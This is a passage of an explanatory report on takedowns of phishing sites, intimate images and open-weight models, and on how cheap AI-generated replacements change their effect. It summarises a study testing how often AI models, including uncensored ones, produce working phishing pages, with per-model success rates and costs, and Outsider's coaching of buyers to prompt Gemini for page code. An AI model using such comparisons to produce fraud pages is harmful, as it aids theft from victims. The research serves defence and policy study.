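# Can takedowns limit misuse when replacements cost almost nothing?

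## What a takedown removes and what has to be replaced

A takedown is the removal of a website, domain, account, file or AI model by its host, a platform, a company or the police. Banks, technology firms and governments have long used takedowns against fraudulent websites, and now also use them against sexual images published without consent and AI models that people have altered for abuse. The abuser must then spend money or time to replace what was removed. Generative AI has made some replacements quick and easy to produce. A person with little skill can use it to make a convincing fake website in minutes, or a new image to replace one that a platform deleted. How much a takedown still achieves depends on what it removed and how much of that AI can replace.

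### A phishing campaign from page to cash-out

A phishing site imitates a trusted website to collect passwords or payment details. Many people who run such sites rent the software. One supplier, a China-based business called Outsider, began selling phishing kits and hosting in July 2023. The FBI, Google and the network company Lumen Technologies took action against it in June 2026. The FBI estimated the losses at $1.9 billion, with targets in 55 countries, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

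The phishing pages themselves were cheap to make. Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* reports that customers of the service, Outsider, paid as little as $88 a week through a bot on the messaging app Telegram and could put up a fake bank, toll or delivery page within minutes. Google alleged in its complaint that Outsider also gave subscribers tutorials on prompting Gemini, Google's AI model, for the pages' code. If a host deletes one of these pages, the customer has already paid for the week and can put up another in a few minutes.

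The page needs an address, so someone registers a domain, often a misspelling of a real company's name. Losing the domain means paying another registration fee. The customer also has to resend the batch of text messages, because those already sent point to the old address.

The domain points to a server. Outsider used machines at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, and used Cloudflare's network to obscure them, according to ThreatCluster's *Dismantling of The Outsider Phishing-as-a-Service Platform*. If the host closes the operator's account, every site on it goes offline. The operator must then open an account elsewhere, probably in another name, and reinstall the software.

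The scammers reach their victims by text message. In *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a news report that Google worked with AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to block many of these messages. Like a takedown, blocking forces the sender to replace something, either the phone numbers or the wording that the filters catch, though it removes nothing from the internet. Some messages still get through. ThreatCluster reports that the research group Tapetum Labs identified 123,638 victim IP addresses (the network addresses of people's connections) across more than 1,000 phishing domains, an average of at most about 124 per domain. Removing a domain protects people who would have visited it later, but not those who have already entered their card numbers.

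The cash-out happens away from the website. Krebs on Security (2025) describes how this works with Lighthouse, a similar kit. The victim hands over a one-time code, and the scammers use it to link the victim's card to a mobile wallet on a phone they control. They usually load several stolen wallets onto each phone, then wait 7 to 10 days before selling the phones or using them for fraud. The page may be long gone by then, and the thieves lose nothing if it is removed at this stage, though they do lose something if a bank cancels the card.

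The FBI's Operation Ghost Hook targeted the supplier rather than individual pages. CyberScoop reports that investigators seized the domains of Outsider's core administrative servers, a Shopify storefront, roughly $100,000 from payment wallets and thousands of other domains. They also took the Telegram bot that sold the software, according to PYMNTS's *AI Scam Surge Prompts Google to File Lawsuit*. A seizure on this scale affects every customer at once, and the operators have to rebuild their sales channel and reputation as well as their machines.

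News reports disagree on what was seized, which makes a large difference to the cost of replacing it. Tom's Hardware and ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* describe seized servers, while CyberScoop and SecurityWeek describe seized domains belonging to those servers. A server that has lost only its domain still has its data and can be reached at a new address.

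### Who can remove what

| Target | Who can remove it | Usual authority | What the abuser must replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (a page, post or image) | Platform or host | Terms of service, copyright notice, statutory deadline | The item, or a variant of it |
| Account | Platform | Terms of service | An identity and any followers |
| Domain | Registrar or registry, sometimes on police orders | Contract terms, court order, seizure warrant | The address and every link to it |
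| Server | Hosting company or police | Terms of service, court order, seizure warrant | A hosting account and the installed software |
| Model repository | Model-hosting site or the uploader | Terms of service, copyright notice | A download address |
| Whole service | Police and companies acting together | Court orders and warrants | Most of the above, plus customers |

Whole services include booters, paid websites that flood a chosen target with traffic to knock it offline.

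Terms of service are the contract a user accepts when opening an account. A company can enforce them the same day without going to court, but only within its own service. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a rights holder can notify a host that a file infringes copyright, and a host that ignores a proper notice risks losing its protection from liability. Such notices help little with an AI-made image of a real person, because the person shown generally owns no copyright in it.

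Court orders can reach several companies at once. Google's suit against Outsider relies on racketeering and trademark law (Swift, 2026, *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*). Google had sued Lighthouse seven months earlier and said that a temporary restraining order, an emergency order from a judge, effectively shut Lighthouse down within hours of the filing, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini*. That is Google's own account, and it doesn't show where Lighthouse's customers went. Displacement, the movement of abuse to another site, service or method after a removal, is plausible here but hard to show because Outsider had been trading for more than two years before Google sued Lighthouse. Schneier said of the Outsider suit, "Not sure this will have any effect, but I support the effort."

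Police can seize domains under a warrant. The U.S. Department of Justice, working with the Dutch National Police, used a warrant from a federal court in Texas to seize the domains of sites where a seller called Saim Raza had offered phishing toolkits since at least 2020. A US warrant binds companies in the United States, which probably helps explain why domains registered through US companies made up so much of the Outsider seizure.

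### A statutory deadline: the Take It Down Act

Legislation can also set a deadline for removal. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including "digital forgeries", which are images that were made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. The victim sends the platform a signed request that locates the image, states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

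The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and to sites that publish such images as a regular part of their business. Broadband providers and email are exempt. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for removing it, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A separate part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

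The law's wording leaves two gaps when replacements are easy to make. First, the 48-hour deadline runs from the removal request, not from publication. Takedown lifetime, the time from an abusive item's appearance or first sighting to its disappearance, can therefore far exceed 48 hours even on a platform that fully complies. If a victim finds and reports an image three weeks after someone posted it, the platform can comply by removing it on day 23. Second, the duty to remove copies covers only "identical" ones. An abuser with an image generator can make a different picture of the same person, which the victim then has to find and report separately.

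The National Law Review reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal duty, has advised businesses to use hashing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which lets a platform recognise an image it has removed before. Some hashing methods can still match an image after it has been cropped or compressed, but a newly generated image has no earlier fingerprint to match.

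Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC (2026) warned of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

Within days the FTC also wrote to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexualised one. The companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. In its template for these letters, the FTC said they were not a formal determination of a violation. A nudify site could apparently satisfy this part of the Act by adding a request process and following it, because the removal duty applies to published images, not the tool that makes them.

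In late September the FTC was still asking the public to report missed deadlines (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). No lawsuit or fine under the 48-hour rule had become public by then, so it is too early to judge whether the penalty changes how platforms behave.

### Removing a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People share the weights through repositories, which are pages on a model-hosting site. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can run and alter these models without oversight by the original developer. It also reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An uncensored model is an open-weight model altered so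 that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

When a hosting site removes a model repository, it stops new downloads from that address. Copies already on people's computers keep working and can run offline, with no account to close or server to seize. Anyone with a copy can also redistribute the model by re-uploading or repackaging it under another account, in another format or on another site. A phishing page, by contrast, stops working when its server is taken down, though a platform may log either removal as one deletion. Removing a repository mainly affects people who have not yet downloaded the model, and the effect on them depends on how easily they can find a surviving copy.

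### The five parts of replacement cost

Replacement cost is everything an abuser must spend to get back to work after a removal, including money, time, identities and lost audience. It has five parts:

- Generation: making the page, image, text or code again.
- Hosting: a new server, domain or place to store files.
- Identity: the accounts, phone numbers and payment details under which the abuser deals with companies.
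- Audience: reaching people again, by resending messages or by winning back followers, search ranking or customers.
- Downtime: the earnings lost while nothing works, roughly daily earnings multiplied by return time. Return time runs from a service's removal to its first working reappearance.

AI mainly lowers the cost of generating replacement content. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a takedown a scammer pays $200 for a new page, $20 for hosting and a domain, $30 for a fresh account and $150 to resend messages, and loses two days at $100 a day. The takedown costs the scammer $600. If AI makes the page free, the cost falls to $400. If the scammer also returns in half a day because there is no designer to wait for, it falls to $250. Most of that is the $150 for resending text messages to reach victims again, which a better model does not make cheaper.

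AI saves less if the phishing page was already cheap to make, as it often was. Schneier cites nearly 300 ready-made templates for Outsider, and Krebs on Security reports that Google counted more than 600 for Lighthouse. PYMNTS reports that, according to Google's complaint, a version of Outsider's software that predated the AI-assisted one was used in the theft of at least 36,000 payment cards. AI may matter more where no template exists, or where each target needs different material.

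AI can also reduce the labour in the other parts. An abuse pipeline is an automated chain that produces, publishes and replaces abusive material with little human work. It might register domains and open accounts as well as write pages, but its owner still has to pay the registrar, get past any identity checks and find people to deceive.

### Availability, harm and deterrence

A takedown can make an abusive item less available, reduce the harm it does to people, and deter further abuse, but evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. Availability is whether people can still reach the item. Harm depends partly on exposure, the number of people who see or use the item before its removal. Deterrence is whether the people behind the item, or others watching, give up or hold back.

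A takedown can have one of these effects without the others. A phishing page may no longer be available, but it can still cause harm if thieves are waiting to spend from the cards it collected. An intimate image that resurfaces on an obscure site is still available, but its exposure has fallen because few people see it there. The seizure of Outsider's sales bot may frighten customers who think the FBI now knows who they are, even if they could rent another kit the same afternoon.

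Companies and police often report how many items they removed, but that number measures none of the three. It depends on the unit they count. SecurityWeek reports that Google identified 9,000 fake websites and more than 1 million URLs (individual web addresses) for Outsider, while Swift gives Google's figure as more than 1.5 million fake websites.

The count can also rise because sites are cheap to replace. Google estimated that Lighthouse's users created 200,000 fraudulent sites in 20 days and attacked more than 1 million potential victims, according to Axios' *Google sues China-based scam operators flooding Americans' phones* (2025). That is only about five per site. If abusers replace every removed site with two new ones, the defenders' total will look better each month. Some of those removals would hit sites that the abusers had nearly finished using. Krebs on Security cites a finding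 by the security firm Silent Push that the group behind these texts rotated its domains frequently, with about 25,000 active in any eight-day period.

Phishing sites also differ in how much damage they do. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed phishing attacks from start to finish in *Sunrise to Sunset* and found that a small number of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89.13% of victims. A handful of well-chosen removals could therefore prevent most of the harm, and a team that missed those campaigns could leave most of it in place even after removing nine sites in ten.

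Losses are a better measure than site counts, but loss figures also need care. PYMNTS reports that Google put losses from Outsider's recent campaign in the millions of dollars, whereas the FBI's $1.9 billion figure covers about three years of the platform's activity. A drop in fraud after June 2026 could look large or trivial depending on which figure an analyst uses as the baseline.

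## What theory and simulations predict when replacement is cheap

When a host removes a phishing site, whether a replacement is worth paying for depends on how quickly a site earns money, how long it stays up and how much a new one costs the scammer. A small model shows how these quantities interact. Its dollar figures are invented, so the proportions matter more than the amounts.

### How much a site earns before removal

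The average number of abusive sites online equals the launch rate multiplied by the average time a site stays up before takedown. A group that launches ten sites a day, each lasting 54 hours, has 22.5 online on average. If hosts remove each site after 5.46 hours, the average drops to 2.3. Researchers have reported both lifetimes for real phishing sites.

The group's income falls by less than the number of sites, because a site earns most in its first hours. People tend to open a scam text soon after it arrives or not at all. The model assumes that earnings decay exponentially with a time constant τ, so that the rate at which money comes in falls by about 63% every τ hours. Let V be the total that a site would earn if nobody ever removed it. A site that lasts L hours then earns:

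V × (1 − e^(−L/τ))

With V = $100 and τ = 24 hours, a site earns $63 if it lasts one day and $86 if it lasts two. After a week it has earned $99.91 of its $100, so taking it down then protects almost nobody.

### The break-even lifetime

Let c be the full replacement cost of one site, not only the price of the page. A scammer who cares only about profit keeps launching sites as long as each earns more than c. Removal deters that scammer only if V × (1 − e^(−L/τ)) is less than c, which means that the lifetime must satisfy:

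L < −τ × ln(1 − c/V)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With the same V and τ, the limit shrinks quickly as replacement gets cheaper.

| Replacement cost per site | Hosts must remove the site within |
|---|---|
| $10 | 2.5 hours |
| $1 | 14.5 minutes |
| $0.10 | 86 seconds |

When c is small compared with V, the limit is roughly τ × c/V, so if replacement cost falls tenfold, defenders need to be about ten times faster. People reading abuse reports might sometimes meet a limit of 2.5 hours, but a limit of 86 seconds would require automatic detection or a check before the page goes live.

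If hosting, accounts and text messages still cost $5 per site, the limit stays at 74 minutes even when the page is free. Defenders can also raise the replacement cost, c, directly. A site that lasts 5.46 hours earns about $20, so removing sites at that speed would deter anyone who had to pay more than $20 to replace one.

Low set-up costs predate generative AI. *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018) examines four ways of making money from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In three of them, set-up cost at most 1.1% of one month's revenue. If a botnet earned evenly through a 30-day month, each day offline would cost it 3.3% of that revenue, at least three times the set-up cost. For such a business, the length of the outage matters more than the price of a replacement.

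### Launching more sites to make up the loss

Takedowns can reduce harm even if they deter nobody. Cutting a site's lifetime from 54 hours to 5.46 hours lowers its yield from about 89% of V to 20%. If the scammer does nothing in response, victims lose 77% less.

A scammer who can find fresh victims can simply launch 4.4 times as many sites. The group that launched ten a day now launches 44 and steals the same total as before. To defenders this looks like progress, because daily takedowns have risen from ten to 44 and the average number of sites online has fallen from 22.5 to 10.

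Cheap replacement mainly lowers the cost of the extra sites. If each site costs $10, the scammer must now spend $44 instead of $10 to take in $89, so profit falls from $79 to $45. If each site costs ten cents, profit falls by 34 cents.

A scammer with a fixed audience, such as the staff of one company or the followers of one account, cannot recover the money by launching 4.4 times as many sites, because the new sites all draw on the same people. Even if each replacement picked up where the last one stopped, 4.4 sites would add up to only 24 hours online and yield 63% of V. Getting back to 89% would take about ten sites in a row, and every potential victim would have to follow the scammer from each dead address to the next, which many would not do.

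### Where the model breaks down

The model gives every site the same V, but Oest and colleagues found that a few campaigns accounted for most of the victims. If relaunching costs $10, a site that could earn $10,000 is worth relaunching unless hosts remove it within 86 seconds. The most damaging campaigns are therefore the hardest to deter, but removing them early also saves the most money.

It also gives every site the same lifetime. If removal is instead equally likely at every moment, with a mean lifetime of m hours, a site earns V × m/(m + τ) on average. The yields become 69% and 19% of V, and the scammer needs 3.7 times as many sites rather than 4.4. The break-even limit at $10 rises only from 2.5 to 2.7 hours, so this assumption makes little difference to deterrence.

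The model's assumption that lifetimes stay short when launches multiply is more doubtful, because it in effect assumes that defenders have unlimited capacity. If a team can remove 20 sites a day and a group launches 44, the team will fall behind and the average lifetime will grow. The model also leaves out scammers' costs that might rise with volume, for instance when they run out of phone numbers or identities that pass a registrar's checks.

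The model also assumes that people act for profit. Someone who posts an intimate image of a former partner isn't earning anything, so c/V can't predict when that person will stop. The model leaves out fear of arrest too, which might stop a scammer whose sites are still profitable.

The supply of fresh victims is the assumption that matters most, and there is a serious argument that it fails. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compared phishing to an open-access fishery. The pool of money that phishers can steal, X, grows at a rate f(X) as people open accounts and add savings. Theft shrinks it:

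dX/dt = f(X) − m × H

In this equation H is the total amount phishers steal per unit of time. The multiplier m (unrelated to the mean lifetime above) is at least 1, because a victim who has lost money from one account usually guards the others more carefully. Newcomers keep arriving while phishing pays better than their other options, until average hourly earnings fall to the cost of an hour's effort. By then, according to Herley and Florêncio, phishers have overfished the pool, and additional effort reduces the total stolen.

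The theory predicts that if a new tool makes phishing cheaper, its first users profit for a while, but then others adopt it, effort rises further, and total losses settle at a lower level than before. On this view, an AI system that made phishing pages free would lead to more phishing but less theft. Takedowns would raise costs, which would drive some phishers out and let the pool recover. Total losses could then rise until costs became high enough to reduce them again.

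A finite pool seems to describe one company's staff well, but not everybody with a phone. Herley and Florêncio put annual US phishing losses at $61 million, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey estimate. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million web users typed a password into a phishing site each year and that half of those people lost $200 each, and they warned that the result could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The FBI's $1.9 billion estimate for Outsider alone covers several years and many countries, but it suggests that the pool has grown a great deal since 2008 or was always larger than they thought. AI could enlarge it further by producing convincing messages in languages that scammers used to write badly.

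### How quickly posts spread on social media

Social media posts often earn no money directly, but a similar calculation applies to how many people see them. Researchers have used simulations and records of real posts to estimate how much of a post's spread a takedown prevents.

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled a post as the start of a chain. Each harmful post prompts on average n further harmful posts directly, and each of those prompts more. If n is below 1, the chain eventually dies out after an average of 1/(1 − n) posts, counting the first. Now suppose that the platform deletes every harmful post at a fixed age. Each post then has time to prompt only k others, where k is smaller than n, and the share of harm avoided is:

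1 − (1 − n)/(1 − k)

The size of k depends on a post's half-life, the time it takes to draw half of its direct responses. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. They fitted their model to 479,051 tweets tagged #climatescam and 278,899 tagged #americafirst or #americansfirst, all from the second half of 2022.

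For #climatescam, the typical n was 0.75, which gives a chain of four posts. Removing posts after 24 hours shortens the chain to about 2.8 and reduces harm by 29%. For #americafirst, n was 0.44, and the same delay reduces harm by only 13%. The platform would have to remove those posts within 2.2 hours to reduce harm by 20%.

Removal after a day still prevents some #climatescam posts, even though the typical half-life was only seven and a half minutes, because some responses arrive much later. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled the decay with a power law, under which responses slow down sharply but continue for a long time. By their formula, about 14% of the direct responses to a #climatescam post arrive after the first day, whereas practically none would under exponential decay with the same half-life. Each late response can also start its own chain, so preventing 14% of direct responses avoids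 29% of the posts.

A power law would make deterrence harder in the replacement model because returns would arrive faster at first, as well as continuing for longer. A #climatescam post gets a tenth of its direct responses in about 16 seconds, compared with 68 seconds under exponential decay with the same half-life. If scam sites earned in this pattern, late removals would prevent more losses than the model suggests, but a site would need even less time online to recover a low replacement cost.

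Schneider and Rizoiu assume that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread alike, and that the platform finds every harmful response and deletes it on schedule. They follow the chain of responses to one original post, whose author never posts it again.

### Simulated removal with measured delays

Platforms often take much longer than a day to remove content. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, studied these delays using a public database set up under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms record each moderation decision there, with the dates of posting and removal. Truong and colleagues used the 2024 records in which five platforms had labelled content illegal, and fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays. The estimated mean delays were about 6 days for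 TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube.

These averages combine kinds of content with very different delays. TikTok's mean delay was one day for child endangerment, six for intimate images published without consent and 54 for fraud. YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright cases, which made up more than nine-tenths of its records. The curves also understate the longest delays, so the true averages are probably longer. However, the sample is narrow because Truong and colleagues counted only content labelled illegal, and platforms classify more than 99% of what they moderate as a breach of their own terms instead.

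Truong and colleagues then simulated a network of 10,006 accounts, connected like a sample of real Twitter users. At each step an account could write a new post, reshare one from its feed or do nothing, and it was more likely to reshare appealing, recent and popular posts. About 1% of new posts were illegal. The platform had a fixed chance of removing each illegal post at each step, which the researchers set to produce the mean removal delay they wanted to test. They ran the simulation 70 times for each delay and compared the results with 70 runs without removal.

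With mean delays under nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95% to 100% on every measure. At a mean delay of one day, it reduced views and people reached by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it had no noticeable effect on how much illegal content was in people's feeds. The measured delays for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are all longer than that.

The benefit falls more steeply with delay than in the replacement model. If that model's formula for random removal is set to match the 60% reduction at one day, it predicts a reduction of about 80% at nine hours, compared with 95% in the simulation. Resharing probably explains the difference, because removing a post early also prevents later copies of it.

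Truong and colleagues fixed each simulated account's posting habits at the start and never banned anyone, so accounts can keep posting illegal material after a removal. But they don't respond to removals by posting more often to replace what they lost, or by posting variants to get past a filter. Removal also deletes every reshared copy from every feed at once, which real platforms can come close to only for copies whose hashes they can match.

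In one robustness check, Truong and colleagues varied the share of posts that were illegal from about 0.03% to 1% and found that the percentage reduction from removal hardly changed. With a mean delay of about three days, when illegal content rose tenfold without removal, it rose roughly ninefold with removal. The platform kept removing about the same proportion, so the amount left in people's feeds grew almost as fast as the amount posted, which would benefit an abuser with an automated pipeline.

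### Removed posts on Facebook

Evidence from real posts is less encouraging than the faster simulated scenarios. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) estimated "prevented dissemination", the share of a post's predicted future engagement (likes, shares, comments and similar responses) that its removal prevents.

Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) describes a study that followed more than 2.6 million public posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages between 17 June and 1 August 2023. The researchers checked English-language pages every six hours and Ukrainian and Russian ones every two, recording each post's engagement and whether the post had disappeared. They trained a machine-learning model on these posts to predict how much more engagement removed posts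 would have received.

Half of a post's engagement typically arrived within three hours, and 83.5% within 48 hours. Among the English-language posts, the top 1% drew 58% of all engagement. Removals were rare, at 0.7% of English posts, 0.5% of Russian ones and 0.2% of Ukrainian ones, and they prevented only 24% to 30% of the removed posts' predicted engagement.

According to the university's summary, posts had already reached at least three-quarters of their predicted audience. This is a slight overstatement, since the range of 24% to 30% implies that 70% to 76% of the predicted engagement had already happened. Engagement also differs from audience, because many people see a post without responding to it.

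Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found much the same in an earlier study, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, of Facebook posts by US news sources around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median removal came after 21 hours, and removals prevented 21.2% of predicted engagement. On 12 January Facebook also began to remove older posts. Those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of the posts' future engagement.

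The Facebook results may not carry over to determined abusers. The data come from the public pages of news and entertainment publishers, and most of the posts removed in 2023 were some form of spam. Edelson and colleagues could not establish why each post had disappeared. They also measured each post separately, so if a page reposted the same material, the estimate for the first post would not change.

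### Removal deadlines under the Digital Services Act

A legal deadline for removal may help if most exposure comes in the first hours, but papers disagree about whether EU law sets one. Schneider and Rizoiu wrote that it required removal within 24 hours at the time. The wording that Truong and colleagues quote from the DSA supports their different account. It requires platforms to act on illegal content "expeditiously" and to handle notices "in a timely manner", without giving a number of hours.

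Some national laws did set fixed deadlines. Germany and Austria gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in 2020 because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge's decision. Truong and colleagues share some of that concern, because a platform that faces fines for late removals has a reason to delete lawful posts rather than examine them. They suggest removing posts immediately only in obvious cases and reducing the visibility of doubtful posts during review.

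The 24-hour figure remains in a voluntary code on illegal hate speech. The European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) describes the code as part of the DSA framework since January 2025. Signatories include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025), they promise to review at least half of the notices from approved monitoring organisations within 24 hours and to try to review two-thirds. A review may or may not lead to removal. Independent auditors check the largest platforms' compliance every year.

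As under the Take It Down Act, all these deadlines run only from when somebody reports the content. Most platforms already respond to notices in a median time of under 24 hours, according to the transparency reports that Truong and colleagues consulted. Much of the delay of weeks or months in the DSA database must therefore come before anyone has noticed or reported the post, and a tighter deadline would not shorten that period.

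Better data on exposure may become available. The text of the DSA published by the Council of the EU allows approved researchers to ask the largest platforms how many views an item received before removal. The Commission has also encouraged the code's signatories to report how widely illegal content had spread before they removed it. Regulators could use those numbers to judge a platform by the exposure it prevented instead of its response time.

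### What reposting does to these estimates

None of these studies includes an abuser who deliberately replaces removed posts, but their results give a rough idea of how much reposting would make up for removal. If removal prevents a share r of a post's spread, an abuser who can reach new people with each post needs 1/(1 − r) posts to match the spread of one post that stays up.

| Estimate | Time to removal | Spread prevented per post | Posts needed for the original spread |
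|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu, #americafirst | 24 hours | 13% | 1.2 |
| Goldstein and colleagues, Facebook news posts | 21 hours (median) | 21% | 1.3 |
| Edelson and colleagues, Facebook news and entertainment posts | Varied | 24–30% | 1.3–1.4 |
| Schneider and Rizoiu, #climatescam | 24 hours | 29% | 1.4 |
| Truong and colleagues, simulated views | 1 day (mean) | about 60% | 2.5 |
| Truong and colleagues, simulated views | 9 hours (mean) | about 95% | 20 |

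The last column is a simple calculation from the studies' results, and the rows are only loosely comparable because the studies define spread differently. Still, the gap between the top and bottom rows is large. At the speeds measured on Facebook, an abuser needs four posts to get the spread that three would get without takedowns, which would be a small burden even for a person working by hand. At a mean delay of nine hours in the simulation, the abuser needs twenty posts instead of one. A pipeline that generates variants for a fraction of a cent could easily write those twenty, but finding an audience for each of them is harder, particularly if the platform also takes away the account and its followers.

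Account removal helps only if the abuser can't easily get another account. Unlike the replacement model, *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) assumes that bans are permanent and nobody can open a new account. The paper simulated 10,000 users choosing whether to post over 100 steps, while a moderator could warn them, make a post less visible, remove it or ban its author. Removing a post lowered its author's later activity by 20% on average and the harmfulness of their later posts by 20%. These effects never wore off, so the simulated platforms needed less and less moderation over time.

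Tessa and colleagues based the size of these effects on studies of real platforms, and their estimates are reasonable for people who value the one account they have. The estimates would be wrong for an operator with a thousand disposable accounts, who has no reason to make the software post less after a removal. A simulation of that operator would need to include the price of each new account and a limit on how many the operator could obtain. With a low price and no limit, the need for moderation would not decline.

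Audiences can also undo a removal without the original poster's help. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) reports simulations of anti-vaccine pages and groups in which users sought out such material, reversing some of the early gains from removal. When the researchers kept this demand from becoming engagement, total engagement fell by 79% in pages and 89% in groups. Adding moderators cut it by 59% and 45%, but that required what the paper calls a "standing army" to remove new material as it appeared. The cost of these moderators would continue for as long as people kept posting, and AI makes posting cheaper.

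## Controlled tests of how cheap generation has become

The replacement model and the simulations both depend on how little it costs to make a new item. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for phishing pages. In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent 30,192 requests to 14 AI models for working imitations of the Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo (a US bank) login pages. They checked whether each page displayed, whether it could capture a password and how closely it resembled the original. They compared the results with 64 phishing kits, the ready-made packages of site files that criminals sell and reuse.

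### How many generated pages worked

The models answered 96.8% of the requests, and 96.2% of the answers displayed as a web page. To test whether the pages would work for phishing, Ji and colleagues entered made-up login details into each one and checked whether its code stored them. Only 38.7% of the displayed pages (10,889) passed. In 41% of the failures, the form appeared to submit but saved nothing.

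Of the 64 kits, 37 (57.8%) worked. Three models had higher success rates: GPT-4.1 (89.7%), Llama 4 (79.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (70.9%). The figure for kits is probably too low, because it includes 13 that the researchers could not test. Those kits had only a placeholder where the phisher's own address should go. Of the 51 kits the researchers could test, 73% worked, slightly more than for Gemini.

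The next table combines the results for individual models into the three groups that Ji and colleagues used.

| Type of model | Requests answered | Displayed pages that worked | Mean similarity to the original (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial (4 models) | 93.9% | 69.7% | 2.64 |
| Open-weight (6 models) | 96.3% | 28.8% | 1.84 |
| Uncensored (4 models) | 99.9% | 24.4% | 1.66 |

The uncensored models almost never refused, but they built the worst pages, probably mostly because they are small. All four have only seven or eight billion parameters, and the open-weight models, which are also small but can still refuse, did only slightly better. The uncensored models also accept only text, while the other ten could work from images. A large uncensored model might do much better. Llama 4 gives some idea of how much better, because Meta publishes its weights, although Ji and colleagues class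 it as commercial.

GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, did surprisingly badly. It refused almost a fifth of the requests, and only 34% of its pages worked. Many were generic login pages that didn't mention the brand, and some sent the visitor to the real site without capturing anything. Ji and colleagues don't claim to know why. If safety training is the reason, it can make working pages harder for an abuser to get even when the model appears to comply.

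### How convincing the pages looked

Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people online to rate how similar screenshots of the generated pages were to the originals, from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The main results come from a balanced subset of 36 participants, whose ratings averaged 2.02. GPT-4.1's pages had the highest average, at 3.05. Participants based their ratings mostly on style and layout, followed by missing or broken logos. The models reproduced the brand's name on 84.4% of pages but a recognisable logo on only 18.2%.

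A page with a low score might still fool people, since those who follow a link from a text message don't have the real page beside it to compare, and some won't remember what it looks like. Participants didn't rate the kits, so it is unclear how far the generated pages fall short of what criminals already use. Kits probably look better on average, because they often include the brand's own image files, and 42% of them showed a recognisable logo.

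### Time and money per page

Gemini took 22 seconds and $0.002 to produce a phishing page, while GPT-5.1 took 93 seconds and $0.71. A phisher has to discard the pages that don't work, so a working page costs more. Dividing the cost per page by each model's success rate gives about $0.003 for Gemini and $2.11 for GPT-5.1. Dividing the times by success rate also changes which models look fast.

| Model | Time per page | Generated pages that worked | Time per working page |
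|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22 seconds | 71% | 31 seconds |
| Dolphin (uncensored) | 6 seconds | 11% | 53 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | 93 seconds | 34% | 4.6 minutes |
| Qwen 3 (open-weight) | 149 seconds | 50% | 5 minutes |
| WhiteRabbitNeo (uncensored) | 358 seconds | 30% | 20 minutes |

These times leave out some human work. Before scoring the pages, the researchers picked out 9,383 with problems such as missing brand elements and regenerated them with adjusted requests. A phisher who wanted the same quality would have to do something similar.

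Even so, 0.3 cents is close to free. If the site in the earlier example, which could earn $100, cost 0.3 cents to replace, hosts would have to remove it within about two and a half seconds to make it unprofitable. But Ji and colleagues deliberately left out hosting, domains and any attempt to avoid takedown, and they never sent a page to a victim. A real attacker would have to pay for these too, so hosts would have much longer to remove the site.

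Phishing kits had already made it easy to put the same page up again. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research that found phishers had deployed the average kit on about 47 domains. AI saves work on the first page and on new versions made after defenders have learned to recognise the old one, but not on the other 46 copies.

The study probably understates what a phisher could do in late 2026, because its models date from 2024 and 2025 and nobody corrected their code by hand. But all four brands are famous, and the models may have less information about a small bank's login page.

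### Newer models that write and run code

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) tested about 40 coding agents, which are AI models that can create files, run programs and respond to errors. They included newer models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent tried five times to copy one website, with almost no human help.

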